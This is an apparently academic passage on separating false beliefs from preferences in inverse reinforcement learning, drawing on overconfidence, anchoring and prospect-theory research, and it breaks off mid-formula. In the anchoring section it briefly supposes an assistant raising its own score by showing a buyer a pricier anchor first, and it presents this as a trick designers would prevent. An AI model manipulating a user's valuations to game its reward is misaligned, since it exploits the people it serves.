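The person behaves identically in both cases, but the largest cost consistent with that behaviour is ten times as high in the second. For any believed chance p above 0.7, the limit is (10p − 7) / (1 − p). It is 20 at p = 0.9 and 290 at p = 0.99, so when someone feels almost certain, a small mistake about their belief greatly changes what an observer can infer.

If c is really 30, the short path is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average, and the person would do better on the safe path. An assistant that assumes the person's beliefs are accurate has ruled out any c above 5, so it would recommend the short path again. An assistant that accounts for the false belief has not ruled out c = 30. It hasn't determined c, but it can ask the person or wait for more choices.

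Optimism makes the inference even harder because the believed chance of success now depends on c. With the formula above, once ω exceeds about 0.03, the person takes the short path whatever c is, so an observer can learn nothing about c from the choice. A larger penalty makes failure worse, but it also makes failure seem so much less likely that the short path still looks better.

The person may have made the choice because of false beliefs or a low cost, or they may know the odds and like taking risks. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* makes this point about young people, who seem to make riskier choices, possibly because they are more tolerant of risk rather than more overconfident. An observer choosing between these explanations would want evidence about what the person believes.

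### Inferring beliefs from tasks with known goals

One way to get that evidence is to watch people when their goal is already clear. Reddy, Dragan and Levine developed a method for this in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018). Ordinary IRL infers the reward from a person's actions, but on a set of training tasks this method takes the reward as given and solves for the transition model that would make the person's actions sensible. Evans and colleagues had instead inferred beliefs and preferences together.

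Nobody can observe the outcome a person expected. If a player presses "left" and the vehicle goes down, the recording shows only the press and the downward movement, though the player may have expected to go left. Fitting a transition model to the recording would recover only the real physics, so the method has to infer what the player expected from their actions.

It begins by giving every action in each training task i a Q-value, Qᵢ(s, a). The person chooses according to the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, so good Q-values are ones that make the recorded actions probable. But they must also follow from the known rewards and from the person's believed transition model T:

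Qᵢ(s, a) = Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) [Rᵢ(s, a, s′) + γVᵢ(s′)], where Vᵢ(s) = log Σₐ exp Qᵢ(s, a)

This is the Bellman equation with a smoothed maximum, and with T in place of the true probabilities. Reddy and colleagues then adjust the Q-values and T together to minimise

−Σ log P(recorded action) + (ρ/2) Σ (mismatch between the two sides of the equation)²

The first sum is large when the model makes the recorded actions improbable. The second is large when the Q-values don't follow from the rewards and the believed physics, and ρ sets its weight. If someone keeps pressing "left" when the target is below them, the minimum will tend to be at a T in which "left" moves them down.

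A single task isn't enough to identify T, because if the person is heading for one target, a T in which every action leads straight to that target explains anything they do. Each additional target makes such a T harder to fit to the person's actions, since the Q-values differ from task to task while T has to stay the same. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting T to outcomes that some real action could produce. Under this restriction, the person can be wrong about what a button does but can't believe in a move that no button makes.

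With T, a system can infer what a person is trying to do next, even when the task's final goal is unknown. It uses T to work out where the person expected their action to lead, then carries out the action whose real result would be closest to that. It measures closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Alternatively, an observer can use T in ordinary IRL to infer the person's rewards.

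### Simulated users and real ones

Reddy and colleagues first tested the method on simulated users whose false beliefs they had chosen. In a 7-by-7 grid, they scrambled what a user thought the four direction buttons did. The method recovered these beliefs more accurately as the number of targets increased. Recovery was much easier when the confusion was the same everywhere than when it varied from square to square.

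Another simulated user believed that the arrow keys set a vehicle's speed, when they set its acceleration. This user ignored inertia, as people tend to do when judging how objects move, and so overshot the target or flew out of bounds. The method correctly learned the user's mistaken belief about the physics, and with its help the user went almost straight to the target.

In a third simulation, ordinary IRL failed to recover what a user with scrambled buttons wanted. It succeeded when Reddy and colleagues supplied the user's beliefs, which they had learned earlier. A method that estimated the rewards and beliefs at the same time beat random behaviour but did much worse than the method that learned the beliefs first.

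Twelve people played *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each played 45 rounds with help and 45 without, in an order that varied between players. Unaided players crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity. The learned physics was slower than the real game's, and the players' actions would have been closer to correct under it.

With help, players landed successfully much more often and crashed much less (p < 0.0001 for both). On a seven-point scale, agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Even without help, players agreed strongly (6.42) that they knew how to complete the task, so confusion about the goal probably didn't cause their trouble. Reddy and colleagues trained each player's assistant on earlier players' unaided rounds, and found that training on the player's own rounds produced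 the same model. That suggests the players shared much the same error.

The study doesn't establish that the error was a false belief, because it didn't independently measure what players believed. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people might know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because the real one is too demanding, which would be a planning error. Slow reactions could also look like a belief that the game is slow. The help reduced the lander's average speed by 30%, which might have made the game easier for anyone, and the study had no condition that slowed the lander without using the learned beliefs. Telling players the real physics, or asking them to predict where the lander would go, would have helped separate these explanations.

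### Research since 2025

Knowing the goal has also allowed economists to study beliefs outside the laboratory. Rawat and Rust describe work by Anderson and colleagues (2025) on where professional tennis players aim their serves. The researchers assumed that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. They also put some limits on the form the beliefs could take. They could then infer how servers thought the direction of a serve affected their chances. They attributed the servers' poor choices to distorted beliefs. Professionals have years of feedback and a lot of money at stake, so if the finding is right, experience doesn't reliably correct this kind of error. Rawat and Rust also cite laboratory work by Mu and colleagues (2025), who traced participants' poor choices to beliefs that departed from Bayes' theorem.

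Tennis is a favourable case because everybody knows what counts as winning. Rawat and Rust find relatively little research on distinguishing false beliefs from an inability to work out the best action.

Robotics researchers have begun to design robots that correct a person's beliefs as well as estimate them. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) assumes that a user has a mental model of the world and of what the robot can do, which may differ from the robot's own models. The robot represents objects and actions in English terms, such as "green mug", so it can describe a mismatch to the user. The *Lunar Lander* assistant compensated for the player's error without telling them, whereas a robot that explains the mismatch gives the user a chance to change their mind. Explanation also guards against errors in the robot's own model,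 but it would be of little use to a player who has half a second to fire a thruster.

### When people want to believe it

Some overconfidence may arise because people like to think well of themselves and enjoy expecting good things. If someone overrates their chances for these reasons, what they value causes the false belief, and the distinction between errors of belief and errors of evaluation becomes less clear.

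The optimism formula can describe exactly this. Suppose a person could choose what to believe, and picked the probabilities q that maximise

Σ q(s′) × value(s′) − (1/ω) Σ q(s′) log[q(s′) / P(s′)]

The first sum is how good the future looks to the person. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, which here penalizes beliefs that stray from the evidence. The best q is the true probability times exp(ω × value), rescaled, which is the optimism formula. On this reading, ω measures how easily people can deceive themselves.

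The quiz results count against motive as a complete explanation. People who wanted to feel superior would be unlikely to underrate themselves against others on hard quizzes, and wishful thinking doesn't explain why anybody would exaggerate their risk of cancer. But the participants were answering trivia questions and earned money for accurate forecasts, so they may have had less reason to flatter themselves than somebody thinking about their career. A better test would vary how much people want an outcome, keep the evidence the same, and see whether their forecasts change. The outcome should be one they can't influence, since a larger prize might also make them work harder.

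The method of Reddy and colleagues requires a person to hold the same beliefs in every task, which would not be true if people's desires shaped their beliefs. In that case, an observer who inferred a person's beliefs from a low-stakes game would underestimate their optimism about something they care about.

It would also limit the effect of information. Someone who overrates their score because they have little information should become more accurate as they learn more. But the optimist in the formula starts from the true probabilities and then tilts them, so telling the late student the true odds would leave their forecast as hopeful as before.

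The forecast is false either way, so it makes sense to keep it in the transition model when inferring what the person wants. Whether to correct it depends on whether the person would rather know, which the formula leaves out. If a student wants an accurate forecast, the false one is an ordinary error of belief, even if wishful thinking caused it. A student who enjoys the hopeful forecast also has a preference about what to believe, and may avoid looking at a progress report to protect that belief. An observer who leaves out this preference could infer from the unread report that the student doesn't care about the deadline.

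## Anchoring, which can distort beliefs or values

Anchoring is the tendency for a person's numerical answers to shift toward a number they have just considered. Someone who has just considered a high number tends to estimate high, even when they know it was chosen at random. Unlike wishful thinking, anchoring can affect answers to questions in which the person has no stake. It can also change how much people say they would pay for something, so it may distort a belief in one task and a valuation in another.

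### A wheel of fortune and a social security number

In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got 10 and 45 in the group that got 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

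The *anchoring index* divides the shift in the estimates by the distance between the anchors:

(45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20/55 ≈ 0.36

Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, measured anchoring with an index that is 0 if people ignore the anchor and 1 if their estimates move as far as the anchors do. To make different questions comparable, they first put each question to a separate group without an anchor, then used the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's answers as the anchors. For the length of the Mississippi, anchors of 70 and 2,000 miles gave median estimates of 300 and 1,500 miles, an index of 0.62.

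People can also supply the anchor themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 2,250 for 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 for the same numbers in ascending order, presumably because the students multiplied the first few and guessed from there. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same error in planning. If a thesis needs seven things to go right and each has a 90% chance, the whole plan has a 48% chance, but someone who starts from 90% and doesn't adjust far enough will expect to finish on time. They also attributed part of the overprecision described in the previous section to anchoring, since people who start from their best guess may not move far enough from it in either direction.

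In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) tested whether an arbitrary number affects how much people will pay. They showed 55 business students six products with an average retail price of about $70. The students said whether they would buy each one for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. Some of the answers led to real purchases, and the rules gave students no advantage in misstating their maximum.

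| Product | Average maximum, lowest fifth of digits | Average maximum, highest fifth | Correlation with digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 | 0.42 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 | 0.52 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 | 0.33 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 | 0.33 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 | 0.32 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 | 0.42 |

The students ranked the products much more consistently than they priced them. More than 95% valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one.

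An estimate about the United Nations is right or wrong, so the wheel distorted a belief. The effect on prices is harder to classify. No fact determines what chocolates should be worth to someone, but a student unsure of their quality might have taken the number as a hint. Ariely and colleagues tried to remove this ambiguity by using an unpleasant noise. They played 132 people a 30-second scream over headphones and asked some of them whether, hypothetically, they would listen again for 10 cents, and others for 50 cents. Everyone then named the payment they would need for real repetitions. The average was 40 cents after the low anchor and 60 cents after the high one. It is difficult to identify a false belief that could explain the difference, because these people had just heard the noise and had no market price to guess at. If the result is sound, it is a good candidate for an error of evaluation.

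### Whether prices anchor as strongly as facts

That result may not be sound. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) reports that Maniadis, Tufano and List failed to replicate one of the noise experiments, and that Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis failed to replicate the shopping experiment. Anchoring of factual estimates has replicated better. A project that repeated the classic questions in 36 samples found larger effects than the original study had.

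Yoon and colleagues ran three shopping experiments to find out why the price results disagreed. They found no detectable difference in anchoring between social security digits and numbers drawn from a deck of cards, between a classroom and a laboratory, or between a lesson on market research and an openly described experiment. In the third experiment, the anchors still had an effect even though each participant saw a different number for each product and some were asked to recall what they had paid for similar things. Across all the studies they pooled, an extra dollar on the anchor raised the highest price participants said they would pay by about 23 cents. The average correlation was 0.27, well below the original correlations for most products.

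The effect did depend on whether the anchors fell among prices people found plausible. In Yoon and colleagues' first experiment, about nine in ten participants would pay less than $25 for the chocolates, so raising the anchor from $25 to $75 could do little to change their valuations. For a keyboard, the same increase covered most of the range of plausible prices. The failed replication by Fudenberg and colleagues had the smallest overlap between anchors and plausible prices, though Yoon and colleagues think this explains only part of the difference in results.

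The largest review, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, gathers 2,601 effect sizes. On average, answers given after high and low anchors differed by 0.825 standard deviations, and the effect stayed large after corrections for publication bias. It was smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number or when people had money at stake. Both conditions are standard in the shopping experiments. Anchors do seem to affect prices less strongly and less reliably than factual estimates, but some of the difference may come from how researchers study them. The role of money is uncertain, because *50 Years of Anchoring*, the preprint of the review, also reports a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people in which incentives made no difference.

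Random numbers are a slightly odd test of anchoring for someone building a choice model. Psychologists use them because there is no good reason to be influenced by them. People more often see anchors such as a crossed-out price or a suggested donation, which may carry real information. In that case, some of the shift toward the anchor is ordinary learning.

### Why a number might pull

The explanations of anchoring put it in different parts of the model.

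Tversky and Kahneman proposed *insufficient adjustment*, in which people start at the anchor, move towards a better answer and stop too soon, perhaps at the first value that seems plausible. On this account, the person knows enough to do better but doesn't finish the calculation, which is a planning error even though it results in a false belief. The account also implies that people should stay closer to the anchor when hurried. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested this in four studies with 898 people and found no such effect. They would discard the current version of the model, but still think that some account based on adjustment is the most promising.

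*Selective recall* explains anchoring by what the comparison question brings to mind. To decide whether a German car costs more than 40,000 marks, people think of reasons why it might, and they still have those reasons in mind when they make their own estimate. In an experiment by Mussweiler and Strack that Yoon and colleagues describe, people who had considered a high price recognised words such as "Mercedes" faster, and people who had considered a low one were faster with "Golf". Here the person forms a belief from a one-sided sample of true facts, much as with availability, and an assistant could help by mentioning facts on the other side. The same process could affect what a shopper will pay for wine, if a high number makes them think of the wine's good qualities. Even the shopping result would then be an error of belief, about how much the shopper will enjoy the bottle. The evidence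 for this theory is also contested. Röseler and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Harris and colleagues that failed to replicate one of its key results.

In a resource-rational explanation, people still adjust from the anchor, but stopping early is sensible because thinking takes time and effort. Suppose each step removes 40% of the remaining distance between the anchor and the person's best answer. Two steps leave 36% of the distance, which is about the size of the anchor's effect in the wheel experiment, and a third would leave 22%. Whether the third step is worth taking depends on how much a mistake would matter. A modeller who accepts this would leave beliefs and rewards unchanged, add a penalty for thinking to the planner, and expect anchoring to shrink as the stakes rise. The mixed results on incentives count against that prediction but don't refute it, because extra effort only helps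 people who know which way to adjust. Someone who estimates the freezing point of vodka from that of water knows to go lower, but someone who gets a number from a wheel may not know whether to go higher or lower.

Anchors may also change how people use numbers without changing their beliefs or values, much as someone coming in from the snow might call a cool room "warm". If this explanation, called *scale distortion*, is right, anchoring would affect systems that learn from prices or scores but hardly affect those that learn from choices between objects. Yoon and colleagues doubt that scale distortion is the main cause of anchoring in prices, because it doesn't predict that plausible anchors should have a stronger effect. However, Röseler and colleagues found that anchoring disappeared in the two studies where people answered on a visual scale or chose between two options.

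### Two ways to write it

Suppose a buyer sees a keyboard with a crossed-out price of $80 and would now pay at most $44. A modeller can write the anchor's pull as a weighted average,

stated maximum = (1 − w) × v + w × a

where a is the anchor, v is what the buyer would have said without one, and w is the strength of the pull, which equals the anchoring index. If w is 0.25, roughly the average that Yoon and colleagues found, v comes to $32. After an anchor of $20, the same buyer would have said $29.

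The first option is to treat the average as a shifted estimate. The anchor changes the buyer's belief about the keyboard's quality, while their reward function stays fixed. The keyboard is actually worth $32 to them, but the $80 anchor has led them to expect one worth $44. If they buy it for $38, they expect to gain $6 but actually lose $6. An assistant with this model infers a value of $32 and tells the buyer how the keyboard performs.

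Or the modeller can put the anchor into the reward:

r(keyboard, a) = (1 − w) × v + w × a − price paid

Now the buyer has no false beliefs. After seeing $80, they want the keyboard at $38 and gain $6 by buying it. If they had seen $20 instead, they would have lost $9 by buying it. An assistant that accepts this reward as correct goes ahead with the purchase. It could also raise its own score by showing the buyer a $120 model first, which would raise the buyer's maximum to $54 and the gain from $6 to $16. Salespeople know this trick, and few designers would want an assistant to learn it. They could prevent it by treating the anchor's effect as an error of evaluation and scoring every purchase at v, which again gives $32, but for a different reason.

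Both versions predict the same purchase at every price and after every anchor, so purchase records can't distinguish them. Giving the buyer more information might. If the buyer tries the keyboard for a week and the most they would pay falls towards $32, the anchor had probably changed a belief. If it stays at $44, there may have been no false belief to correct, which is what the noise experiment was meant to show.

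Both versions also assume that v exists. Ariely and colleagues suspect that people often have only a range of acceptable prices, say $5 to $30 for an average wine and $10 to $50 for a rare one. Someone offered the average wine at $25 might say yes or no. If they say yes, they will then be willing to pay more than $25 for the rare bottle, to be consistent. Their later choices look orderly, and an observer will find a stable reward function that fits them well, but its level depends on the first price the person was asked about. Collecting more choices from the same person doesn't average this out, because the later choices follow from the first one. The observer can trust the ranking of the two wines more than the level.

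Both versions of the formula need a correction for implausible anchors, because with a fixed w, an anchor of $10,000 would make the buyer offer more than $2,500 for a keyboard. Since implausible anchors seem to have little extra effect, a modeller could replace any anchor outside the plausible range with the nearest value inside it.

### How strong the pull is, and for whom

Even the right version requires an estimate of w, and the inferred value v is very sensitive to that estimate. For the buyer who says $44 after seeing $80, v is $40 if w is 0.1, $32 if w is 0.25 and $20 if w is 0.4. At a price of $38, the assistant should recommend the keyboard in the first case and advise against it in the other two.

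The main result of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) is that behaviour alone cannot separate biases from preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann use the social security experiment to argue that knowing anchoring exists isn't enough, because a model of the person must also specify how strong it is for each good and each individual. They ask why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The correlation is higher for chocolate (0.42 against 0.33), but people with the highest fifth of digits offered on average $11 more for the chocolates than people with the lowest fifth, and $19 more for the average wine, so which good shows stronger anchoring depends on the measure. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest measuring a bias by regret, the value a person loses by not choosing as well as possible. The buyer who pays $38 for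 the keyboard loses $6 if it is worth $32 to them and nothing if it is worth $40, so calculating regret requires the value that the observer is trying to infer.

Measuring w for one person looks nearly hopeless with current methods. *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* (Röseler, Weber and colleagues, 2024) collected 41 studies in which 9,825 people answered several anchoring questions each. If some people were generally more susceptible than others, those pulled strongly by the anchor on one question should tend to be pulled strongly on the others, but the average correlation between questions was only 0.13. By the standard formula for combining test items, an assistant would need about 28 such questions to reach a reliability of 0.8, a common threshold for a usable score, whereas the typical study had six. Some tasks gave more consistent scores, but those scores often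 mostly reflected whether a person tended to give large numbers.

Anchors may affect most people about equally, in which case one w per type of good would be enough. Or their effect on a person may vary from one question to the next in ways that nobody can yet predict. Until this is known, an assistant would do better to use a range for w than a single value. If w is anywhere from 0.1 to 0.4, the keyboard could be worth anywhere from $20 to $40 to the buyer, so at a price of $38 the assistant has a reason to ask before buying it.

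## Loss aversion, probability weighting and other distortions of value

An anchor shifts what a person will pay for one item, but some biases change how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities in general. The best-known account of these biases is prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992. It describes how people choose between risky options by modifying the expected-value calculation. It uses a curve to convert the amounts gained or lost into subjective values, and it replaces the probabilities with decision weights.

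### The value curve

In prospect theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a *reference point* z₀, often what they have now, rather than by their total wealth. The value of an outcome z is

v(z) = (z − z₀)^α for gains, and v(z) = −λ(z₀ − z)^α for losses

An α below 1 flattens the curve for both gains and losses, so the first 100 gained or lost matters more than the second 100. The loss-aversion parameter λ multiplies losses. In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman estimated α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25 for a typical person.

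Take an even bet to win 110 or lose 100, which gains 5 on average. With λ = 2.25, and α set to 1 for simplicity, its value is

0.5 × 110 − 0.5 × 2.25 × 100 = −57.5

so the person refuses. They would want a prize of more than 225, or a better than 67% chance of winning 110.

The refusal has other possible explanations. Any λ above 1.1 would cause it. A person with no loss aversion would refuse only if they put the chance of winning below 100/210, or about 47.6%, which is a mistaken belief if the coin is fair. Ordinary risk aversion, in which each extra unit of wealth adds a little less utility, fits less well. With the common exponential form of utility, somebody who refuses this bet must also refuse an even chance of losing 800 or winning any amount, and hardly anybody is that cautious.

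An observer also has to work out the reference point. Suppose the person lost 100 earlier in the day and still measures gains and losses from where they stood that morning. Refusing the bet leaves them 100 down, which is worth −225. Winning would put them 10 up and losing would put them 200 down, so the bet is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 2.25 × 200 = −220, and they take it even though their λ hasn't changed.

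### The curve as a transformed reward

Chan and colleagues put the curve into the Bellman equation by passing each reward through a function f:

V(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [ f(r(s, a, s′)) + γ V(s′) ]

Their f is log(1 + r) for a gain and −c log(1 + |r|) for a loss. The logarithm compresses large amounts, c scales losses as λ does, and the reference point is still zero.

Because f acts on the reward at each step, the length of a step affects how outcomes are valued. If we ignore discounting and set λ = 2.25, two of the even bets in a row are worth −57.5 each, or −115 together, to a person who judges them one at a time. A person who judges only the final total faces a quarter chance of winning 220, a half chance of winning 10 and a quarter chance of losing 200, which is worth −52.5 with the same λ. A modeller who picks a time step for convenience is therefore also making an assumption about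 how often people evaluate their gains and losses.

As Chan and colleagues point out, this is just the ordinary Bellman equation for somebody whose reward is f(r). Imagine one investor who values money at face value but gives losses too much weight when choosing, and another who really does suffer 2.25 times as much from a loss. They behave identically in every situation, so an observer can't tell them apart however long it watches. An assistant should still treat them differently. Accepting the bet on the first investor's behalf gains them 5 on average, while accepting it for the second costs them 57.5 in their own terms. (In Chan and colleagues' simulations, loss aversion was also the one bias that never made rewards easier to infer.)

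The two investors make the same choices only while the reference point stays fixed. If it moves, as it did for the person who had lost 100, the unbiased investor's reward would have to depend on the day's history as well as on the money. Some people may have such preferences, but these are closer to the preference for tails after heads that Kőszegi and Rabin called "wacky", and a mistake becomes the more natural explanation.

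### Probability weighting

For a gain that comes with probability p, prospect theory replaces p with the decision weight

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Here γ sets the strength of the distortion and has nothing to do with discounting. At γ = 1 the weights equal the probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman's estimate for gains was 0.61, which gives these prices for a chance of $25 if value is otherwise linear:

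| Stated chance | Decision weight | Average payout | Price the person would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.5% | $0.25 | $1.38 |
| 10% | 18.6% | $2.50 | $4.66 |
| 50% | 42.1% | $12.50 | $10.52 |
| 90% | 71.2% | $22.50 | $17.79 |
| 99% | 91.2% | $24.75 | $22.79 |

People overpay for a small chance of a gain and underpay for a nearly certain one. With losses the pattern reverses, and people pay too much to avoid an unlikely loss and gamble to escape a likely one. Psychologists call these tendencies the *fourfold pattern*. An observer who fits a single degree of risk aversion to all four cases will mistake risk seeking for risk aversion, or the reverse, in two of them.

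When a gamble has several prizes, the weight on each depends on its rank. The modeller applies the weighting function w to the chance of winning at least that much, then subtracts w of the chance of winning more. With a 20% chance of 100 and a 60% chance of 50, the larger prize gets a weight of w(0.2) = 0.26 and the smaller one gets w(0.8) − w(0.2) = 0.35.

Optimism and the illusion of control belong in the transition model because they describe people who are wrong about the odds. The probability weighting formula also alters probabilities, but it probably doesn't belong there, because the people it describes seem to know the odds. In the standard experiments the experimenter states them, and somebody who pays $4.66 for a 10% chance of $25 would presumably still say that the chance is 10%. Kahneman and Tversky wrote that decision weights "do not coincide with stated probabilities", in a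 passage quoted by Wakker (2025) in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*.

The weights also behave differently from beliefs. The weight on a prize can depend on whether better prizes are on offer, but a belief about how likely the prize is shouldn't. In a bet that can be won or lost, the weights needn't add up to 1. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimate of 0.69 for the probability weighting parameter for losses, an even bet gets a weight of 0.42 on winning and 0.45 on losing.

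Telling people the odds is unlikely to help when they overweight a small probability they already know. They may give a long shot extra value because they enjoy hoping for it, or they may be making a planning error by combining the chance and the prize badly. Outside the laboratory, overweighting is often mixed with wrong beliefs about the odds. A homeowner who buys expensive flood insurance may both overestimate the risk of a flood and overweight it.

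### Are these patterns responses to complexity?

Oprea compared lotteries with riskless "mirrors" in tasks that covered both the fourfold pattern and loss aversion. Each task showed 100 boxes, for example 90 that held $25 and 10 that held nothing. Participants received the contents of one randomly chosen box in the lottery, and the average of all the boxes in the mirror, here $22.50 for certain.

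The fourfold pattern was about 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries, and loss aversion was about 80% as strong. The loss aversion result is stranger. If half the boxes hold a gain of $12 and half a loss of $10, the mirror pays $1 for certain, so anyone who prefers nothing is turning down a dollar. People who showed the patterns strongly in lotteries tended to show them strongly in mirrors too, with a correlation of 0.62. Only 14% of participants showed them in lotteries alone.

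If probability weighting and loss aversion are mistakes in handling complexity, as Oprea argues, they are planning errors and reveal little about what people want. His argument seems weaker for loss aversion, which was only 54% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries among students playing for five times the money.

Banki and colleagues raised the main objection, which is that participants were confused. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, reports that 21% of participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing 10% of $25 above 90% of $25, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments.

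Confusion matters here because random answers can imitate prospect theory. Suppose 80% of people price a 10% chance of $25 at its expected value of $2.50, and the rest pick a number from 0 to 25 at random. The average price is $4.50, close to the $4.66 in the table above. For a 90% chance of $25, the average is $20.50, below the expected value of $22.50. The group appears to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, even though none of its members do.

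Among participants who made no comprehension errors, the median price of a mirror was its true value, while the median price of a lottery followed prospect theory. Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that these participants' average mirror prices still follow the prospect theory pattern, and that about three-quarters of their errors are in the direction the theory predicts. Carelessness could also produce this pattern, because on a scale from $0 to $25, most possible wrong prices for a 10% chance are too high and most for a 90% chance are too low. *New Comment on Oprea (2024)* reports that 55% of people valued 90 boxes of $25 below 10 boxes of $25. Those who avoided this mistake priced mirrors much closer to their true value.

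Bernheim and colleagues found that the resemblance shrank once people recognised that a task had no risk. They also question whether a genuine resemblance would show that people's lottery choices are mistakes. Someone who dislikes arithmetic might knowingly treat a mirror as a lottery because they already know how they feel about lotteries. Their choice of mirror would then be a mistake even though their choice of lottery could be sound. Bernheim and colleagues considered six explanations, and their data supported only those of this kind, in which riskless errors imply nothing about risky choices. They studied caution over small stakes rather than loss aversion, so this is only indirect evidence about λ.

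Wakker thinks much of the argument is about the word "preference". Kahneman and Tversky wrote of the patterns' "normatively unacceptable consequences" and never claimed that the patterns were rational. They derived the patterns from general features of perception, which responds to changes more than to levels, so finding the same patterns without risk supports the theory. Wakker also describes 2001 work with Bleichrodt and Pinto that estimates the distortions and removes them from people's choices to recover their underlying tastes. An assistant that did this would treat loss aversion (λ) as an error of evaluation and take the 110/100 bet on the person's behalf.

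There is a case for keeping λ, the loss-aversion coefficient, in a model of what people value. The Cornell students who reconsidered their retirement choices seemed to keep at least some reference-point effects. If a loss will hurt a person more than an equal gain will please them, they are right to give the loss more weight. But if the hurt fades sooner than they expect, part of λ comes from a wrong forecast of their own feelings and is an error of belief.

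A modeller can also write complexity into the choice directly. Dong and Mononen (2026), in *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk*, work out which patterns of choice fit the formula

V = Σ p(x) u(x) − c

where u is the utility of each prize x and c depends only on how the probabilities are divided up. In one version, c depends just on the number of possible prizes. If having two possible prizes instead of one costs more than 5, a person with linear utility refuses the 110/100 bet without being loss averse.

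Adding 110 to every outcome helps to separate the two explanations, because the choice is then between 110 for certain and an even chance of 220 or 10. The complexity cost is unchanged, so somebody deterred by complexity still refuses the gamble. A loss-averse person who counts from zero now accepts it, because no outcome is a loss and the average is 115. One who already regards the 110 as theirs would refuse, so the test depends on the reference point. Complexity costs can't explain the whole fourfold pattern, though, because people overpay for long shots and, with linear utility, a cost can only lower what they will pay. Dong and Mononen note that c could also be negative, which would describe somebody who enjoys gambling for its own sake.

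The comments have so far weakened the evidence that these patterns are mainly responses to complexity, but they haven't shown that people would endorse the patterns on reflection. An assistant could find out more by restating the choice. Over a hundred of the 110/100 bets, the person would gain 500 on average and have about a 31% chance of ending up behind. Someone who would happily take all hundred bets but refuses a single one may just be judging each bet in isolation.

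### Risk-sensitive inverse reinforcement learning

Ordinary IRL assumes that people care only about average outcomes. Majumdar and colleagues dropped this assumption in 2017, and *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (2017) developed their approach further. A person in these models has a set U of probability distributions and judges each action by the worst of them:

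risk of an action = max over q in U of Σ q(s′) × cost(s′)

This is called a *coherent risk measure*. If U contains only the true probabilities, the person is risk neutral. If it contains every possible distribution, they plan for the worst case.

An observer can learn about U from a person's choices. If the person accepts the even bet, no distribution in U puts the chance of losing above 52.4%, and if they refuse, at least one puts it at 52.4% or more. Each further choice narrows down what U could be. In a simulated driving game with ten people, the method reproduced driving styles ranging from very cautious to risk neutral, and it fitted the drivers better than a risk-neutral model did.

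The 52.4% is 100% minus the earlier 47.6%. In any single choice, then, a careful driver who knows the odds looks the same as a pessimistic driver who has them wrong. The method estimates how cautious somebody is but does not identify the reason.

A worst-case rule also can't describe people who overpay for long shots. *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) addresses this by modeling the person with a prospect-theory value curve and estimating its parameters. The curve applies to the difference between what the person gets and what they expected, so their expectation is the reference point. The estimation method starts with a guess at the parameters, computes the resulting policy, and adjusts the parameters to make the observed actions more probable under that policy.

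Estimating λ by watching a person can be slow, because many everyday choices would be the same at any plausible λ. In *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (2023), the observer chooses which situations the person faces. For example, it could offer an even bet to win 190 or lose 100. A person with λ = 1.5 would value the bet at +20 and accept, while a person with λ = 2.25 would value it at −17.5 and refuse. The answer shows only how the person weighs losses, and somebody else has to decide whether the assistant should weigh them the same way.

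### Training losses built on prospect theory

Developers of language models have used prospect theory differently, by building its curve into the training itself. The method in *KTO* (2024), short for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, needs only a label that marks each output as desirable or undesirable, where RLHF usually needs comparisons. It has no separate reward model. For an output y to a prompt x, it defines an implied reward

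r(x, y) = log [ π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

where π_θ is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen copy from before training. The reward is positive if training has made the output more likely.

Training then minimises the average of λ_y − v(x, y), the form of the loss given in *MR-Align* (2025). The value v is

λ_D σ(β[r − z₀]) for a desirable output, and λ_U σ(β[z₀ − r]) for an undesirable one

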